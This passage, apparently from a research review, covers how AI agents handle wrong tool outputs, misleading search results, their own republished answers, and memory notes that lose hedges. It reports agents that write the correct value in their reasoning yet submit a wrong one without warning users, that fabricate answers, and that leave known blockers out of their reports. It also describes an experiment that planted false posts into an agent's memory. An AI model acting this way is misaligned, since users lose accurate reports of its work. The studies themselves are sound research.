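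These measures may miss doubts that an agent has but doesn't express. Yang and colleagues looked for such doubts in the reasoning of two Qwen3 models for which they had the full text, using only runs where the model went on to give the wrong value. In the arithmetic test, the smaller model mentioned a conflict in 87.9% of these runs and the larger in 96.0%. They wrote down the correct value in 73.0% and 64.2% of the runs, respectively. In search, where the models had less to check against, the smaller model mentioned a conflict in 49.9% of the runs and the larger in 59.3%.

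The "conflict" label includes remarks about rounding, formatting and failed code, and a model can write a correct value without treating it as correct. But a model that writes the right number and then submits a wrong one has clearly done more than overlook the problem. The GPT models mentioned conflicts far less often, in 4% to 14% of arithmetic runs, but OpenAI supplies only summaries of their reasoning, which may omit such remarks.

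Yang and colleagues also found that the models' internal activity differs after correct and incorrect returns, even when the model accepts both. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on three models' activity just after the first return from the code executor. Given one accepted correct return and one accepted wrong return from problems not seen in training, the probe picked out the wrong one at least 99.3% of the time.

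These models contained the information needed to separate good returns from bad ones, but they made little use of it in their answers. The probe result does not show that the models represented the values as false. The researchers trained the probe with the right labels, and it may respond to something simpler, such as an unusually large number or an unexpected sign.

Hidden doubts may also explain why studies seem to disagree about reasoning models. In Kraishan's experiment, reasoning models noticed faults less often than non-reasoning models, by 9.3 percentage points. But Yang and colleagues found that reasoning lowered adoption, and when Kaynar and colleagues stopped agents from reasoning step by step, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. Kraishan counted a fault as noticed only if the agent wrote something about it, so a reasoning model that worked through a problem privately and then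 said nothing would count as having missed it. The gap was also clear mainly in Qwen3 and is based on three pairs of models, so it is weak evidence that reasoning makes agents less likely to notice faults.

### Acting on a doubt

Agents often respond when a tool's output looks wrong. In Yang and colleagues' arithmetic test, nearly every model made more tool calls when the executor's output was wrong than when it was right. Whether another call helps depends on what the agent requests. The executor altered its outputs by the same factor throughout a problem, so repeating a calculation gave the same wrong answer, but a program that printed the number 1 would have exposed the fault. In the search test, new queries also returned altered results, so a second search could make the wrong answer look better supported.

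After a fault, the reasoning models in Kraishan's study tried a different action next 10.4 percentage points more often than the non-reasoning models did, but they completed the tasks no more often.

The effect of a fault is hard to measure because agents vary so much from run to run. Kraishan counted a run as recovered if it left the environment in the same state as a fault-free run by the same model. But two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Runs with a silent fault matched a fault-free run 60.4% of the time, and runs with a timeout or a renamed parameter did so about 59% of the time, all within ordinary variation. Only a missing tool clearly lowered the rate, to 39.9%.

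The result for silent faults is less reassuring than it looks, because agents in these tasks often read a value only to report it, and a wrong report doesn't change the environment. An agent that tells a customer the wrong account balance still counts as having "recovered".

Agents recovered about as often when they noticed a fault (55.6% of runs) as when they did not (55.7%), but that comparison mixes easy and hard faults. Among faults of the same kind, the odds of recovery were about 1.5 times as high when the agent noticed. After Kraishan also adjusted for differences between models, the odds were about 1.3 times as high, a difference that could be due to chance.

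An agent can also express doubt about misleading evidence and still follow it. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents misleading search results and counted the hedging words in each agent's first step. With the small model Qwen2.5-7B, more hedging was associated with failure.

An agent misled by its first search can still recover if later searches return correct evidence. Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B misleading results on its first search only and let later searches work normally. The model scored 39.1 on a 0-to-100 measure of word overlap with the right answer, compared with 44.8 when every search worked. When the misleading results continued, its score fell to 9.5 or below. One false result therefore does much less harm than a source that keeps returning them, at least if the agent continues searching.

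### Telling the user

An agent that can't resolve a doubt can warn the user, but agents in these experiments rarely did. Across the search and arithmetic tests, Yang and colleagues found a warning in 4.2% of the final answers that contained a planted error. Most of those warnings came from one model, Muse Glimmer, which warned users in about half of its search answers that contained a planted error. The rate for the other models was 1.5%.

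Models that had written the correct value in their reasoning were no more likely to tell the user about it. The smaller Qwen3 reasoning model adopted a wrong arithmetic value in 355 runs and mentioned a conflict in its reasoning in 312 of them, but it never warned the user. The larger one warned the user in 12 of 173 runs. Without a warning, the user sees a confident number and no sign that the model had worked out a different one.

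Kaynar and colleagues measured the outcome from the user's side, over 2,100 runs with nine kinds of fault.

| Agent | Fabricated | Correct | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 67.6% | 26.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7% | 33.0% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 62.9% | 18.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 18.9% | 55.2% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated answers more than three times as often. When Haiku failed to recover, it was about as likely to give a false answer as to admit failure. Ranking the models by correct answers alone would place them close together, even though DeepSeek-V4 is much safer to leave unsupervised.

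The type of fault also affected how often agents fabricated. When a tool returned part of the data without an error, 38.3% of runs ended in fabrication. When the operating system denied permission to read a file, 15.3% ended in fabrication and 78.1% in an honest report of failure. Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault affects how agents fail more than the choice of model does. Their figures support that only weakly, because the type of fault accounts for about 6% of the variation in fabrication and the choice of model for about 4%.

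"Fabricated" also covers more than made-up numbers. In one run, the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750, because the tool had returned only half of the rows. The agent added the rows correctly but described the result as the total "across all rows" without checking that it had them all. The user still got a false figure, as they would have if the agent had made up a number after an error message.

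Newer models also sometimes fail to report faults they know about. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that in two tests these models failed more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception", and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists a "Broken Search Tool" test among its checks for deceptive interactions with users.

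A missing file is an obvious fault, and an agent whose work stops there has every opportunity to notice it. The agent therefore leaves the fault out at the last step, when it reports to the user. Better models may notice more faults, but OpenAI's result suggests that newer releases are not automatically more candid about them.

### When bad evidence is worse than none

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a wrong tool result leaves an agent worse off than no evidence at all. They kept the agent's instructions, tools and number of steps the same and changed only what the tool returned. It returned correct evidence in some runs, misleading evidence in others, and nothing useful in the rest, where the agent had to rely on what it already knew.

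The main task was to answer questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia pages. In the misleading condition, the researchers returned paragraphs from the wrong pages. They also tested fact checking, and a calculator whose results were wrong by about 10%.

| Task and model | Correct evidence | No evidence | Misleading evidence | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-page questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 | 56% |
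| Multi-page questions, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 | 21% |
| Fact checking, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 | 23% |
| Maths with a calculator, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 | 45% |

In every row, the agent scored lower with misleading evidence than with no evidence. In all but the first row, misleading evidence lowered the score by more than correct evidence raised it. Even with pages that were on topic but did not contain the answer, Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.5, still less than half its score with no evidence.

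The last column is calculated from the other three. Suppose a share p of tasks bring persistently misleading evidence and the rest bring correct evidence. If C, N and M are the scores with correct, no and misleading evidence, the agent's average score with the tool is (1 − p)C + pM. This falls below N when p is greater than the break-even share, (C − N)/(C − M). GPT-4o would score higher without the search tool if more than about one task in five brought persistently misleading evidence. Its break-even share is lower than Qwen2.5-7B's on the same kind of question because its score without evidence is higher, so correct evidence raises its score less and misleading evidence lowers it more.

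GPT-4o's fall to 2.8 may not be entirely due to misplaced trust. The agents had at most eight steps, and GPT-4o used 7.81 on average when the evidence was misleading. Some of its runs may have hit this overly strict limit while it was still searching for something relevant, which is reasonable behaviour, and the score counts a missing answer the same as a false one. All of the models in this study are also old by current standards, so the exact break-even shares are a poor guide to the agents people use now.

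### Is it reasonable to trust the tool?

Tools are usually right, so an agent that rejected every search result that conflicted with its memory would often discard good information, especially about recent events. On this view, agents adopt wrong answers at high rates in these experiments because they sensibly trust tools that rarely fail in practice but that the experimenters have broken.

The objection is strong for arithmetic. Suppose an agent gets 93% of calculations right unaided, the code executor is right 99.9% of the time, and their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the odds favour the executor by (0.07 × 0.999) to (0.93 × 0.001), or about 75 to 1, ignoring the rare cases where both are wrong. A real Python interpreter is even more reliable than this example assumes. An agent that has checked its code should normally believe the output, even if it could have found the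 right answer alone.

The search experiment also gave agents more reason to trust what they found than a single bad web page would. In real searches, a single mistaken page usually appears beside others that contradict it, but Yang and colleagues altered every result that bore on the answer and removed the correct one. If three results agreed, and each seemed as reliable as the local newspaper in the mill example, an agent that took them for independent sources would put the odds at 64 to 1 in favour of the wrong answer. It would need to be very sure of its own memory to reject that answer.

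The override rate only partly addresses this objection. It excludes questions the agent could not answer alone. On the remaining questions, the agent may still be too unsure of its own answer to reject one from a usually reliable tool, and some of its correct answers are lucky guesses.

Another test by Yang and colleagues shows how misleading the measure can be. Agents answered four-option multiple-choice questions about long texts that only a sub-agent had read. The override rate was 91.9% when the sub-agent's reports were wrong. But without the reports, the agents got only 40.3% of the questions right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Many of their correct answers must have been guesses, which gave them no good reason to reject a report from the sub-agent that had read the text.

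The objection is weaker where the agent had strong grounds for its own answer. All fourteen models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, a fact that will not change, yet several switched to Albert II when the search results named him. Agents that weighed their own knowledge properly would give up a correct answer less often when the fact is permanent than when it may be out of date. Across the fourteen models, however, the override rate was 53.9% for facts that never change and 56.1% for facts that change often. Gemini 3.7 Flash did show the expected difference, with rates of 17.4% and 34.4%.

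The objection fails for impossible values, because no record of past accuracy justifies accepting "11" as the chancellor of Germany or a negative number as a power of a positive one. Agents rejected most such values, but they gave an answer of entirely the wrong kind in 6.6% of cases where they knew the right one.

The comparison with no evidence addresses a different part of the objection by measuring how much worse an agent does when it trusts a tool that keeps failing. Trusting the tool improves results overall as long as failures are rarer than the break-even share. None of these four studies measures how common silent faults are in the tools that deployed agents use, so we can't tell from them whether failures are that rare in practice. If silent faults affect one task in a thousand, even an agent that believes everything its tools return will do better with tools than without them.

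But some losses are avoidable even when an agent does well on average. An agent can ignore what a tool returns, so evidence should not lower its average score if it knows how often that evidence misleads. In Zhang and colleagues' main experiment, many of the misleading paragraphs came from pages the agent had not asked for. An agent can recognize that a paragraph is about something else without knowing the answer. If it had set such paragraphs aside and relied on its own knowledge, it could have scored close to 22 instead of 5.

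The reliability of tools also doesn't justify staying silent about a suspected error. An agent may be right to submit the executor's value over its own, since the executor is usually the better calculator. But if the agent has derived a different value and written in its reasoning that the returned one looks wrong, the user would want to know. The agent can report this in one sentence without deciding which value is correct. Tool reliability can explain much of the 68.0% adoption rate for plausible search results, but not why warnings appeared in only 4.2% of the answers that contained a planted error.

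## Search results that contain the agent's own writing

In the experiments above, researchers planted the wrong answers. A web search can also return the agent's own earlier mistake, if somebody has published it.

Suppose the research agent guesses that the paper mill closed in 2019, and the person who asked publishes that year in a blog post under their own name, without linking to the conversation. Later, another agent running on the same model searches for the closing date, finds the post, and cites it as an outside source. The post adds no support for the guess, so the likelihood ratio is still 1. If the blogger had first checked the year in a newspaper, the post would be real evidence, though its text might be identical.

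### Simulating the loop

Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, simulated this loop with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model answers from documents that a search tool has found. They began with 1,019 questions and the pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews (AI-written summaries in Google's search results) had cited for them. In each round, a model read a set of pages and answered the question ten times. It then expanded one or more of those answers into an online article, under instructions not to change the answer. Druck and Smith fed these "self-authored" articles back to the model in three ways.

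- In Replace All, new articles replaced every page after each round, for ten rounds.
- In Replace One, an article replaced one original page per round, for twenty rounds.
- In Search, articles joined the original pages in a growing pool, one per round for up to thirty rounds, and a search tool picked the ten passages most relevant to the question.

Most of the questions were requests for a comparison, such as "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?" Druck and Smith counted these as collapsed when all ten answers in a round named exactly the same people or products. The others were requests for open-ended advice, for example on personal branding, and counted as collapsed when GPT-5.2 judged every sampled pair of answers to be paraphrases of each other.

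By this definition, 1,216 of the 1,528 simulations (79.6%) ended in collapse. Druck and Smith also ran control rounds without adding any self-authored articles. The answers in these rounds varied only as much as expected from random sampling, though the paper gives no figures for them.

A single article produced most of the effect. The table shows the share of questions that had collapsed with GPT-5.2 Chat, the version ChatGPT used at the time.

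| Simulation and question type | Round 1 (original pages only) | Round 2 | Final round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All, comparisons | 3.0% | 28.7% | 88.1% |
| Replace One, comparisons | 3.0% | 22.8% | 88.1% |
| Replace All, advice | 29.8% | 64.9% | 91.2% |
| Replace One, advice | 21.1% | 50.9% | 94.7% |

In round 2 of Replace One, the model's own article was one of five to ten pages. On comparison questions, that one article produced about three quarters of the rise that replacing every page did. The original pages stayed available in the Search simulation, but 77.2% of comparison questions and 75.4% of advice questions still ended in collapse.

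When asked about streamers, GPT-5.2 at first named some people in all ten answers and others in only one or two. By round 5 of a Replace One run, every name appeared either in all ten answers or in none. xQc had gone from half of the answers to all ten, and Ninja, a frequent choice at the start, had disappeared. When Druck and Smith ran the question nine times, different names remained each time.

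Random drift can produce this result even if the model has no preference for its own work. In the simplest version, each new answer copies a randomly chosen answer from the round before. A name that starts in half of the answers eventually appears in all of them or none, with equal probability. The model picks a name partly by chance and later treats its own pick as evidence about who is best, which is the mistake Ortega and colleagues described in their example of the prize and the frog.

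Collapse measures lost variety, not falsehood. Druck and Smith left out factual questions because ten identical answers to a factual question may all be correct. Nobody can say that a final list of the best streamers is wrong, but a user who asks several times will get the same answer each time, even though the original pages differed. The simulations don't show whether a false date would spread in the same way.

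Druck and Smith work for Graphite, a search-marketing firm that also published the study on its own site as *AI Search Collapse*. Some of the questions came from the firm's prompt-tracking tool, and many concern the kinds of comparison that marketers care about. Druck and Smith released their raw data, so others can check the results, but the choice of questions limits how far they generalise.

The set-up also made the problem harder for the model than it might be for a real agent. The model saw each page labelled with a number instead of its web address, and it had to answer in one pass with no chance to investigate. Only the model published anything new in the simulated world. How often agents retrieve their own answers on the real web is unknown.

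### Why the model cites its own articles

Druck and Smith looked at which pages the model cited in round 2 of Replace One, when one self-authored article competed with the original pages. Self-authored articles had a citation rate of 38.9%, compared with 7.4% for original pages that an AI-text detector classified as human-written and 9.4% for those it classified as AI-generated.

The self-authored articles had a higher citation rate than the original pages even after the researchers accounted for page quality. The researchers had GPT-5.2 score every page from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. The self-authored articles scored 1.23 points higher for directness and also scored higher for relevance, thoroughness and organisation, but not for accuracy. Among pages with top scores for directness, relevance and organisation, the citation rate was 38.2% for the 75 self-authored articles and 13.3% for the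 118 originals. In a regression that adjusted for all eight scores, self-authorship added 26 percentage points to a page's citation rate, while AI authorship of an original page added nothing.

Druck and Smith read this as a sign of self-bias, but their controls do not rule out another explanation. The article expands an answer the model has just given based on nearly the same pages, so it already contains most of the model's next answer. Because the model was instructed to cite every page that informed its answer, it would cite such an article often even if it had no preference for its own writing. A top score for directness does not measure how closely the article matches the model's next answer.

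Druck and Smith acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the model favours the content or the style. They suggest adding an article that gives a different answer, or one that another model wrote. Until someone runs those tests, the 26 points are an upper estimate of any preference for the model's own work.

Under either explanation, the article has too much influence. In round 2, the context still contains all but one of the pages the article was based on, so by the no-minting principle the article can add little to them beyond what the model knew from training.

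### Do models count copies as separate sources?

A model could avoid this mistake by noticing that several pages share one origin and counting them once. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested twelve models on 100 invented claims, such as the founding of a town called Veramoor in 1204. The model read five pages whose citations led back to one weak source, such as an anonymous forum post whose writer admitted to guessing.

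Seven of the models presented the claim as established fact in 29% to 96% of cases. In the six models with the highest rates, 79% of those answers cited agreement among several sources. The other five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, presented the claim as fact in at most 5% of cases. These five also accepted 79% to 100% of matched claims backed by independent primary records, so their low rates weren't just due to general caution.

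The better models could have been reacting to the forum post's admission, not to the citations. In a second test, Jiao and colleagues therefore wrote every page in the same neutral style and changed only two citations, so that the pages traced back to either one shared origin or two independent ones. They also asked the models directly to identify the origins. The table gives results out of 100 for eight of the twelve models.

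| Model | Called established, one shared origin | Called established, two origins | Identified the shared origin when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 93 | 100 |
| o3 | 12 | 71 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 50 | 88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53 | 62 | 69 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68 | 75 | 17 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89 | 100 | 91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98 | 98 | 84 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 59 |

Only the first three models changed their answers much when the citations changed. GPT-4.1 could trace the pages to their shared origin in 91 cases, yet it called the claim established in 89. The matching scores in the lower rows don't prove that those models ignored the citations entirely, because a model might be slightly less sure when the pages share one origin and still give the user the same confident answer, "established".

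These results suggest that stronger models can handle copied evidence when they can see where it came from. Every page in this test listed its sources. Published AI answers usually give less information about their origin. The blog post about the mill, for example, doesn't link to the conversation it came from.

Models without that information may respond to how often a text is repeated. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models two conflicting tables about a fictional person, place or product, one attributed to a government agency and the other to a social media user. The models tended to prefer the agency's table. When the social media user's table appeared twice under the same name, every model switched to it, and the average preference shifted by 30 percentage points. The shift was 34 points when two different users each posted the table, but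 only 6 when both users' names appeared above a single copy.

Removing exact duplicates does not solve the problem, because reworded copies of one document can be at least as persuasive as distinct documents. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, gave four models documents that all opposed their initial answer to a controversial yes-or-no question. Distinct documents changed the answer in 63% to 68% of cases, and rewordings of a single document did so in 70% to 77%. The first one or two documents had more effect when they were distinct, but rewordings had more effect as the number grew. GPT-4o wrote the rewordings, while the distinct documents were paragraphs from the web, so some of the difference may come from clearer writing. The effect was weaker when the model had started with evidence on both sides.

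A repeated answer may sway a model even when it has no source. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), a wrong answer repeated six times with no name attached swayed a model in 74.7% of cases, compared with 62.7% when six separate named speakers gave it. A single unattributed line swayed the model most often, in 91.6% of cases, so repetition did not increase the effect in this test.

Copies make much less difference when nothing contradicts them. Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, asked small open models about invented facts that appeared only in the documents provided. Llama 3.1 8B answered 72.6% of questions correctly with one document and 72.1% with five identical copies. It scored 71.6% with five rewordings and 87.8% with five documents of different kinds, such as a news story and a blog post. The experiment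 measured only correctness, so the copies could still have made the models more confident.

Real search products also cite copies as though they were separate support. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examined 256 answers from Tencent's Yuanbao search assistant. In 33.2% of them, the assistant cited several web addresses that traced back to the same evidence. All 256 answers had passed an automatic check for correctness, so a check of the final answer alone would miss this problem.

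### Do search tools favour machine-written text?

A page can mislead an agent only if the agent's search tool returns it. In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested 13 neural retrievers, models that rank passages by how well they match a query. The 14 test collections paired human-written passages with machine-written versions of the same content.

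The result depended on how developers had trained the retriever. Five retrievers trained mainly on examples that people had marked as relevant to a query favoured machine text in nearly every collection. Machine text's share of the top five places, weighted by rank, ranged from just over half to about two thirds. The other eight retrievers had mixed preferences, and some clearly favoured human text.

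Huang and colleagues then trained three of the mixed group on relevance examples, and all three shifted towards machine text. They attribute this to the training examples, in which passages marked as relevant tend to be more fluent and slightly more specific than the rest of the collection. Machine-written passages differ from human ones in the same way, so a retriever that learns to treat fluency as a sign of relevance will also score machine text higher. Fluency can explain only part of this, because the retrievers scored more fluent passages only very slightly higher. The correlation between a passage's score and its perplexity, which is lower for more fluent text, was between −0.02 and −0.03.

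These were research retrievers, whereas commercial search engines also use signals such as links and reputation. The Search simulation used a commercial retrieval tool from OpenAI, which also returned self-authored passages more often than would be expected by chance. That may have little to do with machine style, since each article directly answered the exact question the tool later searched for.

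### An invented company in Google's AI answers

In July 2026, ProPublica reported a case in which an AI search product repeated invented web content. Reporters were investigating Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals, a registered company in Texas. Its apparent website described a business with more than 850 employees and 28 million barrels of oil storage at six sites around the world. The reporters found no trace of its executives. The phone numbers did not work, and other websites listed the Texas numbers as belonging to a baklava caterer, a taxi service and a doctor's office.

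An unknown person put up the website, apparently with an AI website builder from the hosting company Hostinger. The domain registration led to Hostinger, and the site's code still contained a message inviting the user to request a missing feature "in your next prompt". Google's AI Overview then described the company as real. Nothing in the report suggests that Google's model wrote the site, so this does not appear to be a case of a model citing itself.

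The site claimed the company had won an industry award, and when a reporter searched for the award, the AI Overview named the company as a recent recipient. Anyone who ran both searches would have seen matching answers, but both seem to have been based only on the site. The reporters found this out by checking things the site's maker did not control, such as the phone numbers and the domain registration.

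Google told ProPublica that good information may not exist for such uncommon search terms. Hostinger took the site down. ProPublica also mentions a BBC reporter who published a made-up article naming himself the best technology journalist at eating hot dogs. Google's AI and ChatGPT soon repeated the claim. AI tools make such pages cheaper to produce, but a person wrote this one, and AI search products can repeat human inventions just as easily.

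### "I wrote this" and "some model wrote this"

An agent that finds a machine-written page needs to know whether the page repeats the agent's own earlier answer. A page that another model wrote after reading sources the agent has not seen may add substantial evidence. Even the same model could have drawn on new sources in a different conversation.

Druck and Smith's detector classified 38.9% of the pages ChatGPT cited in January 2026 as fully or partly AI-generated, and 42.7% in June. These figures include text by any model, so they do not show how often a model reads its own answers. The questions were also weighted towards product comparisons, where AI-generated pages are more common. In the set used for Replace One, 39.7% of the original pages were AI-generated, yet only about 3% of comparison questions had collapsed before the model's own articles were introduced. Ordinary AI-written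 pages were therefore not enough to cause collapse, though Druck and Smith did not test adding more of them each round.

Recognising a model's style would only partly help, since style doesn't show whether the text came from the agent's own earlier answer. An agent that rejected all machine-written pages would also lose accurate ones.

Writing style also fails to reveal the source when a person rewrites a model's answer. Druck and Smith give the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes an article about them in their own words. A detector would correctly classify the text as human-written, but the list would still be ChatGPT's. If ChatGPT later finds the article in a search, it will be reading its own answer.

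## How an agent's notes lose their source and their doubt

A claim can lose its origin in a single step when an agent turns a conversation into a note in its memory store. A model's answer can also lose its origin on the web, when somebody publishes it without a link.

Suppose a user and an agent are writing a program that sends requests to an outside service. The user says, "Someone said the limit may be 500 requests a minute." When the session ends, the agent's memory software saves this as "The request limit is 500 per minute". A week later, in a new session, the agent retrieves the note and sets the program to send 500 requests a minute.

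The remark contained a number and two reasons to doubt it. "Someone said" meant that the user hadn't checked, and "may" meant that the number was uncertain even as hearsay. The agent wrote down only the number. Suppose the limit is either 500 or 100, both equally likely at first, and remarks like this one are right 60% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 divided by 0.4, or 1.5, so the remark justifies 60% confidence in 500. If the agent in the new session gives the note the same weight as the newspaper article in the mill example, a ratio of 4, it will be 80% confident in 500 without any new evidence about the limit.

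An error in such a note can have several causes. The user's informant may have been mistaken, or the service may have changed its limit later. The agent may have run a bad test and recorded the result. Or the conversation may have been accurate, but the note changed its meaning. Better summarising prevents only the last of these, but a note that keeps its source and any doubt about the claim gives a later reader a reason to check, whatever the cause.

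### From a remark to a record

In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested two products that write such notes, mem0 and LangMem. Both use a language model to consolidate a conversation, which means rewriting it as short statements that make sense on their own. Kwon gave them messages about Alice, an invented employee. One message mentioned, between a broken coffee machine and a goodbye, that "Alice made admin last Friday". Both products turned this casual remark into something like an entry in a staff record. mem0 stored "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026", and LangMem stored that she was promoted "last week".

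Kwon tried five phrasings, and both products turned all five into flat statements. When Kwon changed the model that wrote mem0's notes, each of four models did the same to at least four of the five. This is weaker evidence of lost doubt than it seems, because none of the phrasings contained a real hedge. "FYI Alice got bumped up to admin yesterday" is casual but still a plain assertion, so an accurate summary would be one too. The products mainly removed the speaker and the offhand tone.

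In one of two smaller tests that used explicitly hedged remarks, Kwon gave Zep, a memory product that stores facts as a network of linked items, remarks about twelve people. Zep dropped "rumor has it" in 11 of the 12 cases and the name of whoever had made the claim in all 12, but it never turned "probably" into a flat fact. If other products behave like Zep, they are more likely to drop "someone said" than "may" from a note like "someone said the limit may be 500".

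In the other test, Kwon changed only the instruction to the model that writes the notes. The default instruction asked for standalone statements that "a later agent can rely on", which discourages marking a claim as a rumour. A revised instruction told the model to keep any hedge or attribution. When the notes were based on hedged hearsay, this change reduced an agent's wrong decisions from 45% of cases to 10%. The original remarks were the same, so the difference must have come from the notes.

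### What the reader of a note responds to

Losing a hedge matters only if the hedge would have changed what the next reader did. To test whether it would, Kwon put differently worded notes directly in the prompt of an agent that controls access to files. The agent could grant a request, deny it or escalate it to a person. Alice, the user requesting access, was a "viewer", the lowest of four levels, but every note gave her level as "admin", two levels higher. The table shows how often each of five models wrongly granted her access.

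| Note about Alice | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat statement | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Flat statement, attributed to a user | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| Flat statement, attributed to the "system of record" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "Probably" an admin | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| "Rumor has it" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
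| "A user thinks" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Recorded but never verified | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 81% figure recurs because of the mix of requests. Given a flat statement, the models granted everything an admin may have and refused only what required the highest level, "owner". Naming an ordinary user as the source made almost no difference except with Haiku, but adding a hedge nearly always made a large difference. Kwon concludes that agents act on how confidently a statement is worded, not on who made it.

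The conclusion is sound for weak sources but less certain for strong ones. A flat statement with no source already produced as many wrong grants as the test allowed, so an official-sounding source could not have raised the number further, even if the models did give it more weight.

The pattern also held in the other direction. When Alice was an admin but a flat note listed her as a viewer, all three models that Kwon tested denied all her requests, so they were not simply inclined to approve requests. In a second task, where an agent approved expenses against an inflated budget figure, attribution again made no difference and hedges had less effect than in the first.

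When a model consolidates its notes, it states claims without hedging, whether or not anyone checked them. Relying on that confident wording leads to the self-delusion Ortega and colleagues described, though relying on confident wording can be reasonable when a person wrote the text.

Some hedges work better than others. Kwon tested single words and phrases on Sonnet, GPT-4o-mini and Llama. The models wrongly granted access 85% of the time after a flat statement. "Someone said" lowered the rate to between 35% and 45%, and "probably" lowered it to 0% for Sonnet and 35% for the other two. "Reportedly" left the rate at 85% for Sonnet and GPT-4o-mini and lowered it to 60% for Llama. If a memory store keeps only a weak hedge such as "reportedly", a model may still treat the note as fact.

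Some models overlook these words, and others note the doubt but act on the claim anyway, as happened with the faulty calculators and searches. In 18 of the 19 cases where Sonnet granted access based on a "reportedly" note, its explanation mentioned the doubtful source. GPT-4o-mini and Llama never mentioned it. GPT-5.4, the strongest model Kwon tested, wrongly granted access in only 5% of cases across three hearsay phrasings. Newer models may therefore have less trouble with hedges that survive, but they still can't respond to a hedge that the summary has removed.

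### Notes that were true when written

Kwon also built conversations that contain no false statements. Alice becomes an admin, the conversation moves on, and she later becomes a viewer again. When the reversal came up in the same conversation, mem0 and LangMem updated their notes, and Sonnet wrongly granted none of 16 requests. When it happened outside that conversation, both products still listed her as an admin, and Sonnet wrongly granted 69% of requests using mem0's note and 75% using LangMem's.

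In this case the agent's note was accurate when written, but the facts later changed. Kwon writes that such a note does not show its age, but mem0's version included the approximate date of the promotion, which could have prompted a check. LangMem's "last week" is worse than no date, because it seems recent whenever the agent reads it. It is not obvious that Sonnet reasoned badly, since the note was its only evidence and in many workplaces a recorded clearance is enough. Kwon chose the rule that made these grants wrong to see what the agent relied on, and does not estimate how often such cases arise in practice.

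Claims from outside can also enter an agent's memory when the user isn't watching. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution*, studied OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that periodically checks sources such as email and news feeds. These checks run in the same session as the user's conversation, but the user usually doesn't see them. The researchers planted false posts on a copy of a social network for agents, including one recommending a software version with a known security hole. The agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, read a post in the background, and the user later asked it to save its notes.

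The agent stored none of the false claims when it was not asked to save anything. It stored them in 27% of runs after a casual hint to "jot down anything interesting", and in 91% after an explicit request to review the whole session. After the explicit request, the false claim misled the agent in 76% of runs in a new session without web search. When the agent instead browsed a feed with one false post among twenty, it stored the false claim in 29% of runs after the explicit request, and the claim misled it in 18% in a new session without web search.

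Here too, the error began outside the agent, with a false post on a forum. The researchers argue that the agent then loses track of where the claim came from and later treats it as its own knowledge. They measured whether the agent saved the claim and how it behaved afterwards, but not how many of its notes still named the forum. They also tested only one model, on a January 2026 version of OpenClaw, whose developers later changed how it records background checks.

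### True facts joined into an unsupported claim

A note can also go wrong by combining true statements into a claim that nobody made, even when the writer drops no hedge. Suppose the user had mentioned that the old service allowed 500 requests a minute, and later that the new service also had a limit. The writer might then note that the new service allows 500, though nobody had said what its limit was.

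Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, test whether each note follows from what the agent had read when it wrote it. They took 400 unedited notes that models had written from two public collections of long conversations, and split each one into the claims, links and qualifications that must all hold for it to be true. For example, "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" needs evidence that the user moved to Boston, that there was a new job, and that the job was the reason for the move. A note passes only if the evidence supports every part.

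Each note came with citations to passages in the conversation. Liu and Zhao judged it twice, first against the cited passages alone and then with up to twelve more passages that a search found in the earlier conversation. The cited passages were insufficient for 42.5% of the notes in one collection and 51.0% in the other. In about 60% of those cases, the additional passages supplied the missing support.

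Most of the insufficient citations therefore belonged to correct notes, and anyone who later checked only the cited passages would have discarded them. After the wider search, roughly a fifth of all notes still lacked support. In these cases the error began in the summary, as in the following examples.

| In the conversation | In the saved note | What changed |
|---|---|---|
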